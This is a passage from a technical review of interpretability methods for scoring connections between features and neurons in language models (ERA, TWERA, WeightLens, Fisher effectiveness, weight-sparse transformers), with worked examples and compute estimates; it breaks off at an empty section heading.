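This approach builds on Dunefsky and colleagues' 2024 analysis of transcoders. They split a feature's direct contribution to a later feature into an input-dependent activation and a fixed virtual weight, $d_i \cdot e_j$, where $d_i$ is the earlier feature's decoder vector and $e_j$ is the later feature's encoder vector. Attributions between sparse autoencoder features on either side of an MLP can't be split this way, because the MLP's response to a small change varies with the input.

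Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn with this split by trying to work out what some features respond to without reading any text that activates them. For one feature in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, they used activations on a hidden prompt to find several relevant earlier features. They then interpreted those features from their weights, by taking the dot product of each encoder vector with every token's embedding. The best-matching tokens were semicolons at the current position, and surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier ones. They guessed that the ninth-layer feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text that activated it most strongly confirmed this. The researchers could interpret the earlier features from weights, but they needed activations to know which ones to look at.

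### Expected residual attribution and TWERA

*Circuit Tracing* combines the two parts into one score. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ji} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ji}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)$ is 1 when the later unit is active and 0 when it isn't. For ReLU units, this is the average attribution edge between two units at the same position, leaving out the rescaling.

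The second score, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which the later unit is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ji} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j\, a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ji}$$

TWERA uses this weighting because weak activations are often polysemantic. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on five tokens where one source is active, and an activation of 1 on fifty tokens where another source is active. If the two sources have equal activations and virtual weights, ERA is ten times as high for the second source, while TWERA is the same for both.

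For a full example, take 1,000 tokens and a later unit that responds to computer code. It is active at strength 2 on 20 of the tokens. Three earlier units connect to it:

| Earlier unit | Activation | Tokens shared with the code unit | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python keywords | 4 on 20 tokens | 10 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Korean text | 4 on 20 tokens | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
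| Always active | 10 on every token | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The Python and Korean units have the same virtual weight, but only the Python unit ever contributes to the code unit's activation, and both averages reflect this. As a side effect, the always-active unit in the third row scores half as high as the Python unit with a tenth of the virtual weight, though its activation carries no information about whether the text is code.

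We can read TWERA as the average contribution a source makes while the later unit is active. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[a_j]$ doesn't change the ranking of a single unit's inputs, since they all share the same divisor. It can change the ranking of a unit's outputs, because ERA favours later units that are active often.

### Global weights in an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

The researchers behind *Circuit Tracing* calculated these scores for cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The virtual weight therefore uses a sum of decoder vectors:

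$$V_{ji} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_{i,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_j$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the layers that the two features read from. One such weight can represent computation that takes several MLP layers in the original model, so it isn't directly comparable to a weight between two neurons.

Their main example is a feature in an 18-layer research model that prompts the model to say the name of a game. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to or from it were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. When the researchers ranked the connections by TWERA instead, many more made sense. The two clearest connections from the first list, to another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top. The comparison covers only one feature, and the researchers judged the lists by eye.

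The original analysis also covered all the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens, and counted a connection as unused if its two features were never active together. Most of the smallest weights were unused. More surprisingly, a significant share of the largest positive weights were also unused, even among the top one in a million. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic production model, but the original analysis identifies the model as the 18-layer one.

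Many pairs of features could be unused simply because each feature is rarely active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on a typical token. An average feature is therefore active on about one token in 114,000, and two unrelated features would be active together on about one token in 13 billion. We would expect most pairs to be unused in a sample of 150 million tokens whether or not their weights are interference. The unused large weights are stronger evidence of interference, since a large positive weight should make two features more likely to be active together. *Circuit Tracing* calls the result suggestive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which these connections matter.

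TWERA also gives high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights, as it did for the always-active unit in the table. So the score not only removes large interference weights but also moves some connections up the ranking mainly because their units are active together.

Another way to use data is to restrict the set of units without changing the weights. For two-digit addition, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the raw virtual weights between them were interpretable. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the raw weights also had a clear structure. Features for one of the numbers being added feed features that act like entries in an addition table, and those feed features for the sum. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for outputting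 a number that ends in 5.

Addition is unusually easy to check because researchers can run every problem and see exactly when each feature is active. The researchers also had some success outside arithmetic. When they used TWERA to trace the inputs of a harmful-request feature in Haiku, they found features for a variety of specific harms. But they mostly found connections across the whole model difficult to understand, partly because of interference and partly because neither score includes paths through attention heads, which the attribution graphs do include.

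### Testing the scores where the answer is known

In a toy model, researchers can compare scores that take little compute with the true effect of removing each weight. Olah and colleagues tested the size of the virtual weight, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often the two units are active together. They used the loss definition to decide which weights are real.

For each score, they plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights that are selected). They then argued that recall is the wrong goal because some real weights matter far more than others. They replaced it with "loss gain", the sum of the loss effects of the selected weights, and found the results much more promising.

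A rough calculation shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose there are 205 real connections with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a score selects the strongest 90 along with 10 interference weights. Precision is 90%, but recall is 44%. If the harm from removing a connection grows with the square of its strength, those 90 account for about 82% of the total harm. The selection therefore looks much better by loss gain than by recall, although it misses more than half of the real connections.

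Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 on their replica of the block-structured toy model. They added their own learned ranking and expected gradients, which averages each weight's gradient at random points as the weights shrink towards zero. Both did far better than the four scores that take little compute. Expected gradients was best at finding the connections built into the task. Both methods came close to a perfect ranking of weights by their individual effects on the loss.

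This toy model is a hard test for scores based on joint activity. Each input is active 30% of the time, independently of the others, so almost every input is often active at the same time as every regularly active output. The model has few pairs like the Korean and code units, the kind that ERA and TWERA remove most easily. The scores may therefore do better in language models, where many units deal with subjects that rarely occur together. Expected gradients, however, needs a gradient for every virtual weight, which is easy for 16,384 weights but much harder for trillions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still identifies a need in large models for scores that take little compute, like ERA and TWERA.

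### What an average can miss

*Circuit Insights* objects that TWERA depends on the dataset. A connection between two features for Portuguese law will score near zero on English web text, even though the model has the same connection on any text. One reply is that a score is meant to describe the model's behaviour on a range of inputs that researchers choose, as they did for addition. Researchers can also calculate the scores on several datasets and see which connections change. Neither reply helps with inputs that nobody thought to include, and those inputs were a large part of the reason for reading weights.

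Rare connections are a related problem, and here the two scores behave differently. Suppose a source is active at 4 on one token in a million and has a virtual weight of 0.5 to a later unit:

| Later unit | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| Active only on those tokens | 0.000002 | 2 |
| Active equally strongly on 1% of all tokens, including those | 0.000002 | 0.0002 |

When the source unit is rarely active, TWERA keeps its connection to a later unit that is also rarely active. If the later unit is often active, the rare source almost disappears among that unit's other inputs. A hidden trigger for an otherwise ordinary behaviour would be an example of this second case. If the dataset contains no example of the trigger, every score here except the raw weight is zero.

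Two units may also be active together because they respond to the same text, without either affecting the other. Multiplying by the virtual weight is meant to exclude such pairs, since a pair with no connection scores zero, but superposition leaves almost no weights at exactly zero. An interference weight between features for December and Christmas would easily pass the filter because the two are so often active together. The averages are best at removing interference between unrelated subjects, which is also the kind a reader of the list would be most likely to notice.

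The most serious gap is inhibition, because a connection is less likely to appear the more reliably one unit suppresses the other. Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of −1 to a ReLU unit whose pre-activation would otherwise be 3. The source lowers that pre-activation to −1, so the unit outputs zero. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two are never active together, and both ERA and TWERA are zero.

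Such connections can matter for explaining why a model makes up an answer. *Circuit Tracing* describes "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. When the model makes up an answer, researchers need to know why those features were inactive. Researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. This method works when they already suspect what is being suppressed, but it doesn't let them search a whole table.

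A better general answer is to calculate what the later unit would have done without the connection. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this for connections into transcoder features. With a ReLU in place of the paper's activation function, the effect on one token is

$$\Delta a_j = \text{ReLU}(z_j) - \text{ReLU}(z_j - a_i V_{ji})$$

In the example, $z_j = -1$ and $a_i V_{ji} = -4$, so the effect is $0 - 3 = -3$, which shows the inhibition. The new formula takes more computation than ERA because the virtual weight is inside the ReLU, so the formula has to be evaluated separately on every token where the source is active. ERA only requires recording one average for each pair and multiplying it by the virtual weight at the end. The paper uses the result as part of Fisher effectiveness, a score for how much a weight changes the model's output.

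### WeightLens

*Circuit Insights* takes the opposite approach and tries to avoid datasets. Its method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if its virtual weight is an outlier compared with the others. WeightLens then uses the outliers to describe transcoder features, working from the first layer upwards:

1. It takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding and keeps the tokens that stand out, by at least 4 standard deviations in GPT-2 Small and 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.
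2. It calculates the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, keeps those beyond 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those earlier features.
3. It runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The last step matters because the second is permissive. If the weights were normally distributed, about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in an earlier Gemma layer would have weights above 3 standard deviations by chance. Some of the largest positive weights in the 18-layer model were unused, which also suggests that size isn't enough.

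WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. A language model judged the descriptions of about 250 features per layer in Gemma. For producing new examples that activate the feature, WeightLens descriptions were generally at least as good as descriptions based on activating texts. They scored lower on whether the feature responds only to what the description covers, probably because many features also depend on context. Where WeightLens failed, methods based on activating texts also tended to do poorly.

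These results show that weights contain a lot of information about features that respond to particular tokens, but they are weaker evidence about individual connections. A token may activate a feature directly through its embedding rather than through the connection that suggested the token. The outlier rule also excludes real connections of ordinary size, and in the block-structured toy model many real weights were no larger than the interference.

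### Using the scores on neurons

None of these studies calculated the scores for a table of connections between a model's own neurons. Virtual weights can be applied to neurons directly, with two per pair for gated neurons. The other scores depend on units being positive when active and exactly zero otherwise, which is often not true of neurons.

Frequency is the simplest to adapt, but it needs a cutoff because almost every neuron has a nonzero activation on almost every token. In other comparisons, *Circuit Tracing* sets neuron activations below a threshold to zero. For gated neurons, the threshold should apply to the absolute value of the activation, since strongly negative activations also matter.

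ERA can go wrong even for the neurons in GPT-2, whose negative activations are never below about −0.17. Suppose an earlier neuron is active at 3 on 1% of tokens and sits at −0.1 on the rest. Its average activation is $0.03 - 0.099 = -0.069$. For a later neuron that is active independently of it, a positive virtual weight would give a negative ERA. Subtracting the earlier neuron's average activation first would fix this:

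$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,(a_i - \bar a_i)\big]\, V_{ji}$$

This measures how much more than usual the earlier neuron contributes when the later one is active. It would also give the always-active unit in the first table a score of zero.

Gated neurons cause more trouble for TWERA. If a later neuron is active at 2 on 5% of tokens and at −2 on another 5%, its average activation is zero and the formula divides by zero. One solution is to treat each gated neuron as a positive unit and a negative unit, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do, which gives four scores per pair. Another is to average the gated attribution edge from the half rule, multiplied by the sign of the later neuron's activation:

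$$V^{\text{gate}}_{ji}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sgn}(a_j)\,\frac{c\,a_i\,u}{2s}\right] + V^{\text{in}}_{ji}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\operatorname{sgn}(a_j)\,\frac{c\,a_i\,g}{2s}\right]$$

With the sign included, a contribution is positive when it strengthens the later neuron's response, whether that response is positive or negative. Each virtual weight still sits outside its average, so the calculation requires two recorded averages per pair instead of one.

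Averaging would probably remove less interference for neurons than for learned features. If two unrelated neurons are each active on 5% of tokens, both are active on about 375,000 of 150 million tokens. If the earlier neuron is zero when inactive, the connection's TWERA is still a twentieth of what it would be if that neuron were just as strongly active every time the later one was active. With thousands of earlier neurons, many of these leftover interference terms would stay in the table.

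The calculation is feasible for small models. Recording one average for each of GPT-2 Small's 623 million neuron pairs over 150 million tokens takes about $1.9 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or around half an hour on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the same calculation would take four to five days on one such processor, and the averages would occupy about 530 gigabytes.

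## Scoring connections by their effect on output and loss

Scores such as ERA and TWERA measure a connection's effect only on the later unit, so they can't show whether that unit's activation changes the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson measure each connection's effect on the output, using a transformer small enough to score every virtual weight.

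### A small model with 331 million virtual weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one attention layer of four heads and one MLP layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, and its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on English text and computer code. They left out normalisation, so there is no varying divisor $s$, and a contribution is exactly an activation times a virtual weight.

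They then replaced the neurons with a transcoder of 4,096 features. What the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into a separate error term, so the expanded model gives the same output as the original. Its inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and its outputs are the scores of the possible next tokens, called logits. The connections fall into six families:

| Family | What it connects | Number of weights |
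|---|---|---|
| Tokens → logits | inputs directly to output scores | 21 million |
| Tokens → features | inputs directly to transcoder features | 21 million |
| Features → logits | transcoder features to output scores | 17 million |
| Tokens → OV → logits | inputs to output scores, through what each head copies | 84 million |
| Tokens → OV → features | inputs to transcoder features, through what each head copies | 84 million |
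| QK | pairs of inputs, which set where each head attends | 105 million |

That makes about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for each parameter of the original model.

### Effectiveness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions. Suppose a weight contributes $\delta_k$ to the score of each possible next token $k$, and the model gives that token probability $p_k$. Removing the weight multiplies each probability by $e^{-\delta_k}$ and rescales them to add up to 1. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is then

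$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \mathbb{E}_p[\delta] + \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-\delta}\right] \approx \tfrac12\,\text{Var}_p(\delta)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_p$ and $\text{Var}_p$ are the mean and variance when we draw a token with the model's own probabilities. The approximation comes from expanding the logarithm to second order. Averaging over text gives

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\delta)\big]$$

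This variance equals $\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the output, which is why the paper calls the score Fisher effectiveness.

A weight that targets a single logit $j$ contributes $\delta_j = a_i V_{ji}$ to that score and nothing to the others. The formula simplifies to

$$\text{effectiveness}(V_{ji}) = \tfrac12\, V_{ji}^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[a_i^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

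The average doesn't contain the virtual weight, so one pass over the text can collect the averages for every pair. For a weight into a transcoder feature, the calculation starts from the difference between the feature's activation with and without the weight, as in the last section, and multiplies it by the feature's weights to the logits. The scores for QK weights are rougher, because they assume that a shift in attention doesn't switch any features on or off. Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens.

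### Helpfulness

Helpfulness is the rise in loss when we remove the weight, the same quantity as $\Delta L$ in the loss definition of interference. The loss on one token is $\log Z - z_t$, where $z_t$ is the score of the token that actually comes next and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over all tokens. Removing a contribution $\delta_j$ from logit $j$ multiplies $Z$ by

$$r = 1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-\delta_j}\right)$$

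so the loss changes by $\log r$. If $j$ is the correct next token, its score also falls by $\delta_j$, which adds $\delta_j$ to the loss. The average change is

$$\text{helpfulness}(V_{ji}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log r + \delta_j\,\mathbf{1}(j = t)\big]$$

For example, take a weight that adds 2 to a token's score whenever its source is present. The results, per occurrence of the source, depend on how likely the model thinks the target is and how often the target really comes next:

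| Probability in the model | How often the target comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 10% | never | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| 0.01% | never | 0.0002 | −0.00009 |

All three virtual weights are equally large. When the model gives the target a probability of 10%, a weight that helps and a weight that harms have the same effectiveness. When the probability is 0.01%, the weight hardly matters, because other contributions keep the target's score low.

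Comparing the two formulas also shows why harmful weights are surprising. For any weight that targets a logit,

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')\big] - V_{ji}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial V_{ji}}$$

The KL term is never negative. If training could adjust each virtual weight separately until the loss stopped improving, the gradient would be zero and none of them could be harmful on the training data. Harmful weights therefore exist because the virtual weights share a much smaller set of parameters, or because training stopped early. Both may apply here, since the loss was still falling when training ended.

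### The largest weight from "IN"

Some training documents have titles in capitals, and the model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to this prediction. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

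The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths push the score of "utions" down. When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the weight to "T" came first and the weight to "E" second, and the other top weights also went to plausible endings in capitals.

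To the authors' knowledge, nobody had previously used the effect on the loss to show that a specific weight in a trained transformer was interference. This example is particularly clean because both ends of the connection are tokens, so the result doesn't depend on the transcoder and can't be explained by a badly chosen feature.

The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" varies smoothly over ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times lower than the maximum. The weights don't divide into effective and ineffective groups, so any cutoff is a choice about how small an effect to ignore. The virtual weights are much more alike in size, with a median about a third of the largest.

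### When the largest weights are right, and when they mislead

For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, sorting the weights by size works well. The largest positive weights go to the Chinese full stop and to byte tokens that begin Chinese characters. The most negative weights go to tokens from European languages, such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

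Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always separate helpful weights from harmful ones, though. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. This sorting moves the Arabic tokens down, but the most harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones near the top.

One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare one item after another. Position in the text affects this feature both through its largest incoming weights and through attention, but the two inputs nearly cancel. Their sum is at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active, so looking only at the largest weights gives the misleading impression that the feature depends on position.

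The direct weight from the newline token is positive but small, and the strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. The attention heads supply most of the input that activates the feature, drawn from earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". They supply about as much on a space as on a newline. On other whitespace tokens, the negative direct weights cancel this input and keep the feature off or only weakly active.

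ERA would score these negative weights low because it counts only the tokens on which the feature is active. Effectiveness depends on what the feature would have done without each weight, so it includes the negative ones. They are among the feature's most effective and most helpful inputs, along with the newline's small positive weight.

Across the whole model, negative weights account for about 30% of the total effectiveness. The true share may be higher, because the second-order formula underestimates strong suppression. For example, if a weight of −4 lowers a token's probability from 9.9% to 0.2%, the exact KL divergence from removing the weight is 0.094, but the formula gives 0.016. This underestimate could explain why negative weights from features to logits are the only family in the pruning results below where effectiveness doesn't beat the size of the virtual weight.

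### How many connections matter

To compare the two measures across the whole model, Turner, Wu and Batson sampled 1,111 weights, oversampling the most and least effective ones, and measured each one's helpfulness over a billion tokens. They needed this much text because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

In every family, the most effective weights were all helpful. The most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate levels of effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, and the least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. The size of a virtual weight separated helpful from harmful weights much less consistently than effectiveness did.

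The formula linking the two measures suggests why. If we halve a weight's contribution, the KL term falls to about a quarter but the gradient term only to about half. So the gradient term, which can have either sign, dominates when contributions are weak, and the KL term, which is always positive, has more influence when they are strong.

The next test was to remove the least effective weights together and measure the loss on text that hadn't been used for the scores:

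| Weights kept | Approximate number | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

With only 1% of its weights kept, the expanded model has about as many weights as the original has parameters, but its predictions are much worse. Most of the table can be removed with a loss increase of 0.07 nats, but the remainder is still 17 times the size of the original model.

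Whether a better score could remove more weights depends partly on how many are helpful. Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of another 7,765 weights, this time drawn at random. On average, 47.6% were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. Many of the helpful ones had extremely small effects, but tens of percent of the weights still had effects statistically distinguishable from zero.

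Helpfulness is concentrated in far fewer weights. About 2.4% of the weights hold 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and 13.6% hold 99%. In the full model, those percentages would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

Even the smaller figure leaves out a lot. Scaled up from the sample, the positive helpfulness of all 331 million weights totals about 6 nats. If the effects simply added up, the missing 10% would account for about 0.6 nats and the missing 1% for about 0.06 nats. The latter is close to the 0.07 nats that pruning by effectiveness adds to the loss at a similar density.

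These numbers also show how much the loss definition depends on its threshold. Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real in their toy model if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The positive helpfulness values in the random sample add up to only 0.000144, so at most one of the 7,765 weights could exceed that threshold. When a model's performance depends on hundreds of millions of weights, almost every weight contributes very little.

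### Is the choice of units the problem?

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that the main obstacle is now the choice of units. They suspect that no way of scoring the weights would give a much sparser model, because so many weights are helpful. Effectiveness gives results similar to ERA's, and they don't expect refining it further to help much.

The same computation can be dense with one set of units and sparse with another. Suppose any of 100 French word endings makes each of 100 French words more likely to come next. With tokens as units, this takes 10,000 connections, all of them helpful, while a single unit for "French" needs only 100 connections in and 100 out. Deleting some of the 10,000 connections cannot produce this shorter description, whatever score is used to choose them.

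But the model may need fewer weights than the number that count as helpful, because the measurements remove one weight at a time. A weight can count as helpful only because it cancels interference from another weight, as in the earlier example of two neurons that send +1 and −1. Removing both would change nothing. The paths that push down "utions" after "IN" might contain many weights like this.

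*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) gives a general formula for this problem in experiments that replace activations. The effect of changing several components together equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every group of two or more. Twenty components form more than a million such groups, so nobody could measure all the terms for a large table.

A score can account for joint effects without measuring each interaction. Arora and colleagues did this on the toy model of interference with a method that learns a ranking of the weights. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked weights, fades out the rest, and adjusts the ranking to reduce the loss, so the method always scores weights in combination with others. When they kept only the top-ranked weights, this method gave the best trade-off between loss and number of weights.

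Nobody has reported this test on the one-layer transformer. It looks feasible, since 331 million scores take only 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. It would also show how much removing the harmful weights could improve the model. Their separate effects, extrapolated from the random sample, total about 0.5 nats, though part of that is measurement noise. If a learned ranking still needed tens of millions of weights, the case for changing the units would be much stronger.

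The units in this experiment could be improved. Several transcoder features are polysemantic, and Turner, Wu and Batson think the four attention heads probably are too. Polysemanticity in these units doesn't affect the direct connections from tokens to logits, but individual tokens may be poor units for describing a rule about a whole language.

Two studies from November 2026 argue that neurons are better units for interpretability than most researchers have assumed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to prompts about the Gospels and about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and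 Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

If this holds widely, a neuron's outgoing virtual weights should be easier to interpret than its incoming ones, because unrelated inputs can lead to the same output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse units with short, predictive descriptions. But clear units can still have a dense table of connections. For example, tokens are about as clear as units can be, and the direct table from tokens to logits still has interference.

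### Extending the test to pairs of neurons

The model has only one MLP layer, so it has no connections between MLP layers, and these results can't show how much interference such connections contain. Testing them would require a deeper model. The two measures also differ enormously in how much computation they require.

Effectiveness is the cheaper one. In the one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is a fixed list of weights, but in a deeper model the effect of a neuron also depends on the layers above it. We can estimate it by drawing a token from the model's own predictions and calculating $g_j$, the gradient of that token's log probability with respect to neuron $j$'s pre-activation. The average of $g_j^2$ over possible draws equals the variance in the effectiveness formula, so for small effects

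$$\text{effectiveness}(V_{ji}) \approx \tfrac12\, V_{ji}^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{a_i^2}{s^2}\, g_j^2\right]$$

One backward pass gives $g_j$ for every neuron, and the virtual weight again stays outside the average. For a gated neuron, the same formula applies to each of the two virtual weights, with the gradient taken at the matching dot product. The formula treats each token position separately and holds $s$ fixed, though holding $s$ fixed is unnecessary in the versions of GPT-2 without normalisation.

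For GPT-2 Small's 623 million neuron pairs and 537 million tokens, this would take around three hours on a processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, it would take nearly three weeks. The estimate would be inaccurate when inhibition switches a neuron off completely, because the gradient is then close to zero. Exact values would require a separate calculation for each active pair on each token, as Turner, Wu and Batson did for their transcoder features.

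Measuring helpfulness takes far more compute because the closed form works only for weights that target a logit. To score a connection between two neurons, we would have to rerun the model with that connection removed. Running GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens takes about 40 minutes on the same processor. Testing all 623 million pairs would take about 49,000 years, while a random sample of 7,765 would take around seven months, or a week on 32 processors. For the large Pythia model, even a sample of that size would take more than 30 years on one processor.

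Scoring a sample of connections is therefore realistic for a small model. Anthropic's interpretability team is best placed to do this but may have other priorities. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

A shortlist would let researchers concentrate on the connections most likely to matter. For a related problem with transcoders, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* proposes keeping about 1,000 candidate connections per unit, chosen by how often the units are active together. For neurons, effectiveness would be a better criterion, because joint activity would miss most inhibitory connections. Researchers would still need to test some weights outside the shortlist to estimate what it leaves out.

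Even accurate measurements of helpfulness would be harder to interpret in a deep model, because later layers can compensate for a removed connection. Ahmad and colleagues point out that this compensation makes a component look less important than it is. The size of this effect is hard to predict when the removals span several layers. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compares the actual result of such removals with an idealised additive model. The difference consists of one term for each affected layer and a remainder, which has to be measured because the theory doesn't guarantee that it is small.

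*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) detects compensation by removing a main circuit and looking for components that mattered little before but have become important. The same approach could work for neuron connections. Researchers would remove the connection under test, measure the effectiveness of the remaining ones again, and look for any that had risen sharply. They could then remove those along with the original connection to find out how much of its effect compensation had hidden. This would take several more runs per connection, so it would be practical only for a small number of connections.

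## Models trained or decomposed to have few connections

Other researchers make sparsity a training goal instead of scoring the connections of an already trained model. Some train a model, or a replacement for part of one, to have few connections. Others rewrite a trained model's weights as a sum of simple parts, and train the parts so that each input needs only a few of them.

### Training with most weights at zero

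In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and zeroed the rest. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still received gradients, so a weight could become nonzero again if an update made it large enough to be kept.

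Each neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which are called channels. Two neurons can have a nonzero virtual weight only if the earlier one writes to a channel that the later one reads. Take a stream with six channels and four neurons:

- Earlier neuron $P$ writes 2 to channel 2 and $-1$ to channel 5.
- Earlier neuron $Q$ writes 1 to channel 3.
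- Later neuron $R$ reads channel 2 with weight 0.5 and channel 6 with weight 1.
- Later neuron $S$ reads channel 4 with weight 1 and channel 5 with weight 3.

| | from $P$ | from $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| to $R$ | $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ | 0 |
| to $S$ | $-1 \times 3 = -3$ | 0 |

$Q$ has no direct connection to either later neuron, because neither reads channel 3. Each nonzero weight runs through a single channel, so we can see how it arises.

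Most of the models have 2,048 channels. If every read and write vector had four nonzero entries in random positions, a write vector and a read vector would share a channel only about 0.8% of the time, so more than 99% of the virtual weights would be exactly zero, compared with almost none in an ordinary model. The nonzero positions in a trained model aren't random, though, and a channel that many neurons use would create many connections.

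Sparsity doesn't remove the limit on rank, so a stream with 2,048 channels still can't carry more than 2,048 independent connections without error. But Gao and colleagues could widen the stream without adding nonzero weights, so more features could have their own channels.

The models also restrict activations by setting all but the largest quarter of the values to zero whenever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. A virtual weight therefore transmits nothing through a channel that is set to zero at either the write or the read.

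### A circuit for closing strings

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it by training an on-off mask over the neurons, the attention channels, and the points where layers read from or write to the stream. The training minimized a combination of the task loss and the number of units kept. They fixed the switched-off units at their average activation over the training data and used the same mask for every prompt and token position.

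One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the string. Their outputs make channel 985 positive after either kind of quotation mark. They make channel 460 positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
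2. A later attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening mark and copies the value of channel 460 to the last token. The sign of that value determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

Gao and colleagues treat the head's query as a constant in this circuit. To check this simplification, they fixed the query at a constant value across all the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

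The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit from the weights, without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, because its six channels have 283 such connections.

The string circuit shows that individual weights can be readable, but it has no direct connections between MLP neurons. Its connections link neurons to channels, and its two neurons affect the output through an attention head. A virtual weight between two MLP neurons would combine at least two such connections, one that writes to a shared channel and one that reads from it.

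*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined a wider range of weights, testing whether single parameters can be explained on their own. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero parameters in weight-sparse models could be explained this way, far more than in dense models. The comparison included the coding model from Gao and colleagues and the smallest Pythia model.

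### What sparsity costs

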